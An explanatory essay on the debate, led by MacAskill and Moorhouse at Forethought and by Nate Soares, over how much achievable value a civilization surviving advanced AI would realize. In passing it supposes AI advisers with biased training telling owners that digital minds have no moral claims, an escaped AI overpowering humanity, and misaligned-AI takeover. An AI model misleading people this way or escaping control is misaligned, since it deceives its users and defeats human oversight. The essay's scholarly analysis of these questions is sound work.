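# How close a surviving post-AI civilization would come to the best achievable future

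## What the question asks and how the answer is measured

Most writing on the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence is about whether advanced AI will kill humanity or permanently take control away from it. A smaller literature covers what happens if humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI without extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The civilization that follows might achieve nearly all the good within its reach, or it might waste most of it, possibly without anyone alive at the time noticing. Published estimates of the share it would achieve range from almost all to under one percent, and some writers doubt that the expected value of such a future is positive.

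Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher there, and Philip Trammell, an economist, co-wrote parts of it. MacAskill splits the value of the long-run future into two quantities. "Surviving" is the probability that the world avoids a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if the world avoids that loss, as a share of the value of a very good future. The dispute is over the size of this share, called the expected fraction, or F.

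### Why advanced AI makes the question pressing

The case for taking up this question now, rather than leaving it for later, rests on a forecast of rapid technological progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI research effort, after matching the human total, would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. If this is roughly right, people alive today will make decisions that seemed to belong to distant descendants.

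MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress to more than double average incomes, and robot labor could raise them far beyond that. This abundance would be welcome, but it would not determine how people use their wealth, and the same technology would bring choices that no society has faced.

Digital minds are AI systems whose welfare might matter morally. Nobody knows what would make such a system conscious, and there could be enormous numbers of them. Companies would have commercial motives both to build AIs that seem to have feelings and to train them to deny having any. If these systems can suffer, giving them no protection could be a moral disaster, but giving each copy a vote would hand most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

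Another concerns space, where one early round of claims could settle who owns nearly all the matter and energy that civilization will ever have. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes from Earth could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. The minimum energy needed to send a one-kilogram probe toward every one of those galaxies at 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. Star systems also look easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled them first could plausibly keep them.

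This early settling is called lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become effectively permanent. In the past, rulers died, and their successors wanted something different. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how such turnover could stop. A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that its working descendants had not drifted. Digital people need not age. Parents and companies could choose the preferences of the beings they create, and adults could edit their own. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is a personal judgment, not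 based on a model. Even if it were much smaller, a good deal of the future's quality would depend on the next few decades.

### A scale built from gambles

Saying that a civilization keeps 10% or 90% of the achievable value requires a unit, which should not depend on a particular theory of what is good. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, defines one using gambles. It compares a guarantee of some future X with a lottery that gives a probability p of a "best feasible future" (defined below) and extinction otherwise. As p rises from near zero to near one, the lottery goes from worse than the guarantee to better. The value of X is the p at which the two are equally good.

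Suppose X is exactly as good as a 40% chance of a best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. Then X is worth 0.4. A coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so it is better than a guarantee of X.

This is a harsh verdict if X is a pleasant place, which shows how strong a claim a low number is. Anyone who is sure that a guarantee of X is better than the coin toss values X above 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own pessimism looks unintuitive for this reason. They also separate what is better from what is right. A person could hope that the coin toss happens because it is the better prospect, and still think it gravely wrong to toss the coin on everyone else's behalf. So the scale does not presuppose consequentialism, the doctrine that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. It also does not require objective moral facts.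 Someone who denies that there are any can read "better" as "what I would prefer after ideal reflection".

The method does need some structure, which comes from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It requires that:

- of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good (completeness);
- if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity);
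- no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it cannot be outweighed by something else (continuity);
- mixing two prospects with the same third one leaves their order unchanged (independence).

If these conditions hold, numbers can represent the ranking, and we only have to choose the zero point and the size of the unit, as with a temperature scale. Some serious moral views don't meet the conditions. A question about fractions has no clear answer for someone who believes that certain futures can't be compared, or that there is no such thing as impartial goodness. Forethought calls the assumption of completeness "very substantive" and leaves it for further work.

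Extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Only one future in ten thousand would be better, and it could score above 1. The percentile is based on the probabilities that a much better informed observer would assign to possible futures. It is also relative to one moral view at a time, so a hedonist and a religious traditionalist would pick out different futures. Whether this is the right standard is disputed.

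Two thresholds come up often. A mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5, and a near-best future, which Forethought also calls a eutopia, is worth more than 0.9. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth exactly as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55.

F is an average over many possible futures, so different outlooks can produce the same figure. F would be 0.1 if every likely future were worth about 0.1, or if there were a one-in-ten chance of a best feasible future and a nine-in-ten chance of a future worth almost nothing.

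### Linear and bounded views

The score of an ordinary good future depends heavily on whether value grows in proportion to size. On a linear view, the value a civilization can achieve is proportional to the resources it uses well, so twice as many galaxies, used equally well, produce twice the value. Each region adds its share regardless of what happens elsewhere. Total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, is the standard example. Forethought puts the number of galaxies that civilization could affect at 20 billion (twice the count in the earlier paper), so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. Someone who holds a linear view must also rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above the certainty of a happy and peaceful civilization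 that never leaves the solar system.

Many people reject linearity because of that last comparison. The usual alternative is a bounded view, on which total value cannot exceed some ceiling and extra galaxies add less and less as a civilization nears it. If the ceiling is low enough, a modest but excellent society may already achieve most of the possible value. In one of Forethought's illustrations, which uses made-up numbers, the same small utopia scores 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on a bounded one. Two people can therefore differ widely over F while agreeing on every prediction about what will happen. But a small utopia can also score low on a bounded view. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is vast and full of other civilizations, humanity changes the total so little that the view behaves like a linear one. A small utopia scores high on a bounded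 view only if the ceiling applies to the difference that humanity makes, and even then much depends on how the view weighs bad things against good ones.

### What a low score leaves out

The small utopia in that illustration is what Forethought calls common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings suffer minimally. On a linear view, this world scores close to zero. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* suggests that the gap between the present world and common-sense utopia may be very small compared with the gap between common-sense utopia and the best feasible future.

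Forethought says that futures with a low score would still be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". In an online question session, *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse conceded that talk of fractions has a "missing mood", because a score near zero suggests something barren and hollow, while the joy and discovery in such a world would be real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far.

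Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe open to human influence was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, that discovery lowered the score of every future that stays on Earth by the same factor, without making any life in those futures worse. A low score measures how far a future falls short of what was achievable, and it can be low because so much was achievable.

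### Survival multiplied by the fraction

Finally, a formula connects F to the value of the future as a whole. MacAskill and Trammell derive it in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), where "value" means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe.

They begin by dividing expected value into a near-term part, up to the year 2100, and everything later. They then assume longtermism, in the sense that the later part is so much larger that it decides which actions are best. The later part splits according to whether civilization survives this century (the upright bar means "given"):

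EV(future) = P(survival) × EV(future | survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future | no survival)

Non-survival means that something has happened by 2100 to lock the future into a value of zero, so the second term is zero by definition.

A civilization could still get through this century and perish in the next. If almost all value lies in the very distant future, an early death of that kind also leaves a total close to zero, so only the branch with survival in both periods counts:

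EV(future) ≈ P(survival this century) × P(later survival | survival this century) × EV(future | survival in both periods)

MacAskill and Trammell next assume that nothing people do now changes the middle factor. They grant that this is not strictly true, but think that relaxing it would strengthen their case. A factor that is the same for every action cannot alter which action is best, so they divide it out. What remains is the two-factor model, with S for the probability of survival:

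expected value ≈ S × F

With S at 80% and F at 10%, the product is 0.08, or 8% of the value of a best feasible future. Because of the division, this is a score for comparing actions. To get the future's expected value, one would have to multiply the probability of later survival back in. The model also assumes that F is positive, so better odds of survival raise the future's expected value. Some writers dispute this assumption.

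Hardly any future is worth exactly zero. Even after a takeover by AI with alien goals, something of slight value might exist, and the strict definition would count that as survival. MacAskill and Trammell therefore loosen the definition. They count an outcome as near zero if it lies within 0.1 percentage points of zero, and they define survival as nothing this century having essentially guaranteed such an outcome. The classic takeover scenarios then count as non-survival. Futures full of suffering still count as survival, since they lie far below zero, and they lower F.

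The 0.1-point rule has awkward results, some of which its proposers acknowledge. Whether an AI takeover or human coup counts as a failure to survive or as survival with a low F depends on how much value the winners go on to create. Read literally, the rule also applies to common-sense utopia. On a linear view, that world is worth only 0.01% of a best feasible future, well within the limit. An event that permanently settled humanity into it would therefore count as non-survival, even with a hundred billion happy people alive.

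Where that line is drawn affects any comparison between published estimates. Suppose extinction is impossible, and half of all futures get locked into almost no value this century while the other half average 0.2. A forecaster using the 0.1-point rule would report an S of 0.5 and an F of 0.2. A forecaster who counts only literal extinction as non-survival would report an S of 1 and an F of 0.1. The product is 0.1 in both cases, but the values of F differ by a factor of two even though the forecasters agree about what will happen.

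## The view that most value would be lost even after survival

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the fullest case for a low F. They argue that moral mistakes could cause a civilization to miss most of the value within its reach, even if it survives, grows enormously rich and gives nearly everyone what they want.

### How MacAskill's estimate changed

MacAskill put F below 1% at the time of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), his book on longtermism, and between 5% and 10% by August 2025. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Moorhouse, describes this change and some of the reasons for it.

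Even if only a sliver of possible futures are anywhere near the best, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this alone doesn't justify a very low figure, because people might aim for those futures. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet airplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. Similarly, people might work out what the best futures are like and steer toward one, or those who care about getting there might strike deals with everyone else. Arguments of this kind raised MacAskill's estimate to nearly 10%, and a closer look at them then brought it down a little. The essay doesn't say how much each argument contributed.

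No revision seems to have followed in 2026. MacAskill (2026) posted the series' *Supplement* on the Effective Altruism Forum that April and presented it as a copy of the existing text.

The 5–10% range is a judgment that has to average over rival moral views as well as possible events. Averaging over moral views requires a common scale for views that disagree about how much is at stake. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that the choice of scale can reverse which of two options looks better, so the range is less firm than it appears.

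### From a small target to a low fraction

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing for an uninhabited island. The expedition is more likely to succeed if the island is large, if the crew can navigate, or if a few scouts in small boats can get there on everyone's behalf.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great. To test this, they consider the futures that would be likely if civilization survived but people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes, whatever those are. They call a moral view "fussy" if it counts very few of these futures (less than 1%, say) as mostly great, and "easygoing" if it counts many. They argue that most plausible views are fussy. On a linear view, even a civilization that used almost all the reachable resources would fall short unless it used them for something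 close to the single best purpose. Bounded views allow more waste, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of them are demanding in some other way, for instance by requiring a future with almost no suffering.

The argument depends heavily on this first step, which MacAskill openly treats as unsettled. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion that Tremlett (2025) hosted, he said that plausibly only a tiny percentage of the possible uses of resources come close to the best one. But he also said that the easiest way for a near-best future to be very likely, given survival, would be if value had an upper limit. He saw serious problems with both linear and bounded views, and was not excited about any positive view.

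Even if few possible futures come close to the best achievable one, civilization would reach one of them if most people with power came to hold the right moral view and wanted to act on it. Forethought reports that a surprising number of readers of early drafts expected this. Some thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and then pursuing it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would come to agree on what ultimately matters, partly because much of what they agree on now is useful on almost any view of it. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but a civilization with plenty of all three would have to decide what to use them for, and people may not agree on that. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to fit in. The Mormon church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government,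 and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could become large ones as they do more.

Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual errors and bad reasoning that may lie behind many moral disputes, but they could not make people want to learn what is right or act on it. Politicians today, for example, choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. Similarly, someone buying a birthday present for a partner may suspect that long, impartial reflection would lead them to conclude that the money should go to strangers, and still buy the present.

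Moorhouse and MacAskill then argue that agreement about ethics is hard to expect whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, inquiry might find them, but the truth could seem so alien to most people that they would ignore it or prefer not to learn it. If there aren't, there is no obvious reason for people who start with different views to converge. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer should have them. This is a good argument against expecting complete agreement. How much value would be lost to the remaining disagreement depends on the first step, because if the target is large enough, people who disagree about the details could all still hit it.

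Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people pursuing their own happiness are unlikely to bring about a near-best world without aiming for it. Humanity did become far richer although most people were only trying to enrich themselves and their families. But people have no selfish reason to create additional happy lives that don't benefit them, and they may have a selfish reason to create miserable lives that serve them.

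The remaining possibility is that a minority with the right values bargains for resources that others care little about. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the most likely route to a mostly-great future, though concentrated power or value-destroying threats could block it. Because some of these routes may work but each can easily fail, they conclude that F is low but well above zero.

### Three ways to lose value without noticing

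To make these abstract arguments concrete, Moorhouse and MacAskill list many mistakes that could make even a rich and peaceful world go badly wrong. They do not claim to know the right answer in each case, but they argue that there is "often no safe option", meaning no choice that would give a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

If the law goes on treating digital minds as it now treats software, for example, people will own them and do what they like with them. A great deal of value could then be lost even if the minds don't suffer, because they may live much worse lives than they could have had, and they would probably far outnumber biological people. On some moral views, owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, even if that being is happy and likes its work. And if death is bad in itself, switching these minds off or heavily altering their learned parameters could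 amount to killing on an enormous scale.

Giving digital minds full rights, including the vote, would answer those complaints but would soon put them in control of politics. To someone who thinks human values are distinctively important, that might mean losing almost everything worthwhile. Protecting digital minds from abuse but denying them the vote would still seem unjust to anyone who objects to inequality between humans and digital minds in itself.

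Such a society could seem fine to those living in it. Owners would have a strong motive to believe that the digital minds they use as tools have no moral claims, and AI advisers with biased training might tell them so. Forethought points out that developers could also design these minds never to complain, and even to enjoy their servitude.

The second case is about what makes a life go well. Hedonists say that only the quality of conscious experience matters. Objective-list theorists say that things like knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also count in their own right. Others say that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. The choice between these theories rarely makes a practical difference today, because money, education and good health usually make people better off on all three.

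A civilization that could design new kinds of beings would have to choose which ones to create. If it filled the galaxies with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth, almost everything of value would be missing on an objective-list view. If it filled them with people who strive, learn, make art and fall in love, a hedonist could call that a tremendous waste of resources that might have supported far more bliss. Dividing the resources equally among the three theories of wellbeing would still lose two-thirds of the possible value on a linear view that gives no value to the other two uses.

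These populations would probably not complain, since a being in permanent bliss has no grievance and one whose every preference is satisfied has, by definition, what it wants. MacAskill has written in an online comment that later generations may not want to correct the mistake. If hedonists control one society, people who think wellbeing means getting what you want control another, and the hedonists do in fact produce more value, there is no particular reason to expect the second society to switch.

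The third case is the ownership of space. If AI sets off explosive industrial growth, settling other star systems could begin within years or decades. Letting settlers keep whatever they reach first would favor those most willing and able to grab it, possibly a very small group with similar values. If everyone alive instead got an equal share, which seems fairer, but had little chance to trade it, many star systems would go to owners who had no use for them, wasted them or used them to do harm.

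Leaving most of space untouched would avoid both problems, and on some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, preserving it forever may be the only good outcome. But anyone who thinks a planet full of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaced would see this as an almost total loss.

People on Earth would hardly notice a mistake here, because nobody's life gets worse when a distant galaxy is empty or badly used. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that most people now do not find it at all intuitive that a society would be better simply for having more people in it, even if those extra people would be glad to be alive.

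The three cases do not all depend on the same moral assumptions. Someone who thinks one excellent solar system is close to the best achievable future can regard the misuse of distant galaxies as a minor loss. That person could also tolerate considerable error about wellbeing, provided civilization understood it correctly in enough places. The mistreatment of digital minds is harder to dismiss, because it could happen in a civilization that never left its solar system, and because it may involve serious wrongs as well as missed opportunities.

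### Moral catastrophe as the normal condition

Forethought also appeals to history, claiming that most people since the invention of agriculture have lived amid a moral catastrophe. Their societies practiced slavery, subjugated women, punished prisoners with great cruelty or fixed a person's rank at birth. These practices rested on moral beliefs rather than scarcity, and often even the victims did not see clearly that the practices were wrong.

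Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present is no exception. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery, and this suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. If so, the world today may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

Readers who care little about animals can reach a similar conclusion for other reasons. On most religious views, the majority of people follow the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans can point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, environmentalists to the destruction of species and ecosystems, and socialists to extreme inequality and alienated workers. These views can't all be right, and some of what they condemn may be harmless or good, but the present world falls badly short by the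 standard of whichever is closest to the truth.

The argument shows that severe and widely accepted flaws are common, but it is little help in estimating the size of F. "Deeply flawed" could mean that a society has lost a third of its potential value or nearly all of it, and Forethought claims only that the loss is a significant fraction. The list also contains only views that are strongly critical of the modern world. Someone who mainly wants people to be free and comfortable would have fewer complaints, mostly about poverty and oppression, which advanced AI might help to end.

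### Whether abundance and moral progress would remove the flaws

Moorhouse and MacAskill state this objection with an analogy. A person with severe chronic pain may have a poor life yet be very close to an excellent one, because a single cure would fix almost everything. Humanity could be in the same position. If its worst failings come from poverty and ignorance, abundance and better knowledge might remove them without anyone aiming at a near-best future.

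One version of the objection relies on wealth. People soon run out of ways to spend more on themselves, while there is almost no limit to the good that money can do for others. So as people become millions of times richer, even a weak wish to do good should end up directing most of their spending. Forethought agrees that most resources will probably go to whichever desires are slowest to be satisfied, but those desires could be selfish. Some people might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, while others might collect galaxies or try to own more monuments than a rival. Resources could also go to a mistaken ideology whose demands are just as hard to satisfy.

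The essay also cites giving by billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that wealth would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this "weakly suggests" that more wealth will not bring proportionally more generosity. The evidence is indeed weak, because annual giving leaves out whatever people plan to donate later or at death, and someone with a few billion dollars is still very poor compared with someone who owns galaxies.

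Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's post launching the series, uses the medieval legend of Cockaigne, a land where food is unlimited and nobody grows old, to discuss abundance. Medieval peasants would probably think that people in rich countries live there now, but these countries are very far from perfect. What looks like utopia today might prove just as modest. The comparison is a useful warning about the limits of imagination, but people used to comfort may also fail to see how good their lives have become.

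The other version of the objection relies on moral progress. Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, adopted democracy and improved the position of women. The World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs, finds that societies tend to become more secular and value self-expression more as they industrialize and then move to a knowledge economy. These changes might continue if growing wisdom and education caused them.

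Forethought replies first that people are judging the trend by values they got from it, so modern values will naturally look like an improvement to them. The causes of the trend may not last, either. Liberal values may have spread because they helped industrial economies grow, and that advantage could vanish once human labor has no economic value. Or the spread may have been an accident that a different outcome in the Second World War or the Cold War would have reversed. It also isn't certain that values are still converging. *Worldwide divergence of values*, by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, found a growing gap over the past 40 years between Western countries and the rest on matters such as divorce and euthanasia, though Moorhouse and MacAskill, who cite the paper, say they have not vetted it.

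They also think that people overlook moral decline. A total utilitarian might regard the fall in birth rates as a huge loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. These examples will persuade only readers who share the moral view behind them, but people with other views can list their own.

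The most forceful reply is that enslaved people, women and colonized peoples helped bring about past progress by arguing, organizing, striking and fighting for themselves. Chickens cannot do that, and neither can people who will never exist because a society chose to stay small. Digital minds designed to be content would not want to. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* raises a similar doubt, noting that past progress has mostly concerned a narrow range of the beings that may exist in the long-term future. Progress could still go further, since outsiders sometimes take up a cause. Many people now campaign on behalf of farmed animals, and Britain pressed other countries to abolish the slave trade. But such outsiders have to persuade a majority that gains from the present arrangement, without the pressure that victims can apply for themselves.

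## The view that a civilization that survives with aligned AI gets nearly everything

A civilization with superintelligent help might find its future mistakes even if the victims can't protest. It would have millions of years to look and much better judgment than anyone has today. Some writers therefore expect a civilization that survives with aligned AI to end up close to the best achievable future, however few possible futures are that good.

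### The optimal track

An early statement of this idea comes from an email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead 2013). Beckstead had questioned Bostrom's rule of putting first the prevention of existential catastrophe, which means either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom replied that extinction is "quite dichotomous" and mentioned the idea that "many sufficiently good future civilizations" would eventually "asymptote to the optimal track".

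To asymptote toward something is to get ever closer to it. If Bostrom's suggestion is right, a society that mistreated its digital minds, for example, would eventually notice and stop, and two societies with quite different starting points would end up almost equally good. Bostrom qualified the suggestion with the words "many" and "sufficiently good". In the same email, he allowed that some things, such as global values and the ability to coordinate, might vary more or less continuously and make the long-term outcome better or worse by degrees.

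In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi take the remark to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve, say, 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

They discuss the idea as one of three possible grounds for a claim they call Dichotomy. The claim is about how much difference intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. Under Dichotomy, the probability distribution of that difference has two separate clusters, one at low or near-zero value and one at high positive value, with little probability between them, and no action we take can move an outcome outside these clusters.

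For F to be high, the optimist needs both dichotomy and what MacAskill and Assadi call a wide basin of attraction, meaning that almost every civilization that survives ends up in the upper cluster. If only one surviving civilization in ten reached the upper cluster and the rest drifted down to the lower one over thousands of years, dichotomy would hold but F would be only about 0.1.

Beckstead's reason for doubt is that future people may not fix some of the problems we leave them, although it is usually fair to assume that they can. If values or social norms have changed, they may not agree that something is a problem. A convention can also become so entrenched that the effort of replacing it outweighs the benefit. A wide basin therefore requires civilizations to correct errors in the same values they would use to look for errors.

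### Soares's seven kinds of future

In October 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep highly capable AI from causing catastrophe, put numbers on a much stronger version of the optimistic view. He and his colleague Rob Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven bins:

| Bin | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | Civilization realizes at least 95% of the future's potential value |
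| Weak Utopia | More is lost, but the result is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilizations whose members lead safer and more fulfilling lives |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
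| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but well short of the worst possible |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

By these demanding standards, common-sense utopia would fall into Conscious Meh on a linear view, because a hundred billion wonderful lives are worth far less than a universe full of fairly happy ones. Soares also expects the best possible future to look unrecognizably alien. He therefore agrees with MacAskill that pleasant futures can fall far short of the best, but disagrees about whether civilization would reach it.

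Soares then considered four scenarios. In the first, humans solve all the problems involved in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. He gave this scenario a 100% chance of ending in Strong Utopia, after rounding, with less than 0.5% for any other bin. That implies an F of about 0.95 or higher, unless the remaining probability includes something far worse than extinction.

In the second scenario, humans never build advanced AI or radically increase their own intelligence. Soares thought this very unlikely, but he used it to explain why giving up superintelligence forever would be a terrible mistake. He gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower humanity, a 30% chance that an AI that had escaped its alien makers' control would do so, and a 20% chance that humans would keep their part of the universe. If there were no aliens, he expected humans to do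 fairly well as long as dissatisfied groups could always leave and start again elsewhere. Without that freedom, he saw a big chance of civilization getting stuck in a bad state.

Even so, Soares's default guess was that a future without superintelligence would be orders of magnitude worse than one with fully aligned superintelligence. Two orders of magnitude would mean a score of 0.01 at most, about as pessimistic as MacAskill was in 2022. Soares's optimism is about aligned superintelligence, not human survival in general.

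In the third scenario, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem takes over tomorrow. Soares guessed that this would be much better than an empty universe but orders of magnitude worse than leaving the universe to unassisted humans. His estimate was low partly because he put the odds of many advanced alien species being conscious at only 1:2 or 1:3. In the fourth scenario, misaligned AI takes over, with about a 90% chance of a universe largely without conscious experience.

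Soares called all these numbers rough, unstable and off-the-cuff, and did not derive them from a model. The first number has a more basic problem because its scenario assumes most of the answer. If people have successfully aimed a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, it would be strange if they did not get it. One reader complained that this amounts to asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes. Someone replied that most people would agree about this scenario, but defended the question as a baseline for the other three.

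AI developers usually mean something weaker by "aligned". They train a system to carry out its users' tasks and avoid catastrophic behavior. Such a system could serve a dictator, a hedonist or a company whose only goal is growth. To calculate F from Soares's number, we would need to know how likely survivors are to aim AI at their ideal values, and how much they would achieve otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 30% chance of doing so and achieving 0.95, and that they otherwise average 0.05. F would then be 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32.

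### Why the builders of AI might aim it well

Soares has reasons to think the first probability is high. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he says that a small group that finds itself with the power to steer the future should use it to stop anyone from destroying the world, then hand the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral growth. If researchers do their job properly, the result should be a "path-independent attractor-well", meaning that the outcome would be the same whoever was in charge.

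The best-known proposal for such a process is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree. Soares guesses that extrapolating his own values would give the same result, or nearly the same, as extrapolating everyone's. This could happen if, for example, his extrapolated self chose to consult the rest of humanity.

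He also expects the people who solve alignment to be unusually careful. Solving such a hard problem takes competence and sanity, and people with those qualities are more likely to see the danger of imposing their own opinions. Once nobody can destroy the world with AI, they can take as long as they need. This argument is reasonable if alignment is as hard as Soares believes. If it is easier, less thoughtful companies or governments could solve it too, and success would be much weaker evidence of good character.

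Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether human values would converge. One critic wrote that there are many ways to extrapolate a person's values, that several may be good and others awful, and that there is no neutral standard for choosing among them. A defender replied that a Catholic and a hedonist would end up agreeing, because Catholicism is false and a person who reflected well enough would give it up. The defender expected agreement on questions like slavery, and argued that where people's tastes differ, as with flavors of ice cream, the universe has room for everyone to live as they like.

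The difficult cases lie between these two examples. One is the question of which kinds of minds should fill the galaxies, which is too important to treat as a matter of taste and which people have barely begun to think about. The defender's confidence about slavery is easy to share, partly because most people already agree that slavery is wrong.

### Reflection with superintelligent advisers

The best reason to expect agreement on the difficult cases is that nobody has yet been able to think about them properly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the activity at all. If the human brain is that badly suited to philosophy, thousands of years of moral disagreement are poor evidence about what better minds would conclude.

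Forethought suggests that each person might one day be able to run billions of simulations of what they would believe after millions of years of thought, with different starting points and ways of reasoning.

Moral reflection helps only if people want to act on its results. Forethought distinguishes two ways of wanting to do good. One person may fight poverty believing it is the best thing to do, but carry on after learning that something else would be better. Another may want to do whatever is best, and would switch. Moral reflection can redirect only the second person. Forethought suspects that most people today would see no sense in such reflection, expect it not to change their views, or find the person they would become through it undesirably alien.

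An argument that would convince people after a million years of thought, with much greater mental powers, may not convince them in an afternoon, even if an adviser explains it one step at a time. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

MacAskill and Assadi test the claim that nearly all surviving civilizations converge by imagining an immortal dictator with total control over the world. No rival or evolutionary pressure constrains this ruler, so the future depends on what the ruler wants. The dictator might find out what is good and not care. If learning the truth would bring a strong motive to act on it, the dictator might prefer not to learn it. This is a good argument against inevitable convergence, but it does not show how often convergence would fail. A curious and somewhat kind dictator might do very well. The outcome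 depends on the psychology of whoever ends up with power, and on whether that person can change course later.

### Why great wealth might favor the good

The argument that abundance would turn even a weak wish to do good into great generosity can be made exact. MacAskill and Assadi write a person's utility as

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral goods. The function f is strictly concave, so each extra dollar spent on oneself adds less than the one before. The function g is at least roughly linear, so the thousandth life saved matters about as much as the first. People with this utility function spend on themselves until another dollar there adds no more than a dollar of moral spending would. Everything beyond that point goes to moral goods.

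Suppose a person gets value f(x) = 10 ln x from spending x million dollars on themselves and g(y) = y from giving y million dollars away. The marginal value of selfish spending is then 10/x, which falls to 1, the marginal value of giving, when x reaches 10. The person therefore keeps the first $10 million and gives away the rest, which is half of a $20 million fortune and 99.999% of a trillion dollars. If the moral motive is a hundred times weaker, so that g(y) = 0.01y, the threshold rises to $1 billion, but a trillionaire still gives away 99.9%. If people in the future own whole star systems, only those with almost no wish to do good would keep most of their wealth for themselves.

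The mathematics is sound, but the objection remains that the desires slowest to level off may be selfish or mistaken. MacAskill and Assadi add that some desires level off for each person but not for society as a whole. One person's desire to be the richest in the world is fully satisfied once they are the richest. But if many people want this, each has a reason to keep outdoing the others, and their combined demand for resources has no limit.

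The simple model doesn't fit billionaires well. With the first set of numbers above, someone with a billion dollars would give away 99% of it, but billionaires give away only about 6% of the income their wealth could earn. Forethought adds that wealth currently correlates very little with the share people give, and that within rich countries the correlation may even be negative. Billionaires may not yet have run out of things to buy for themselves, in which case far greater wealth could still make them generous. Or they may have a desire for status or control that does not level off, in which case it wouldn't. Only the second explanation is bad news for F, and the 6% figure is consistent with both.

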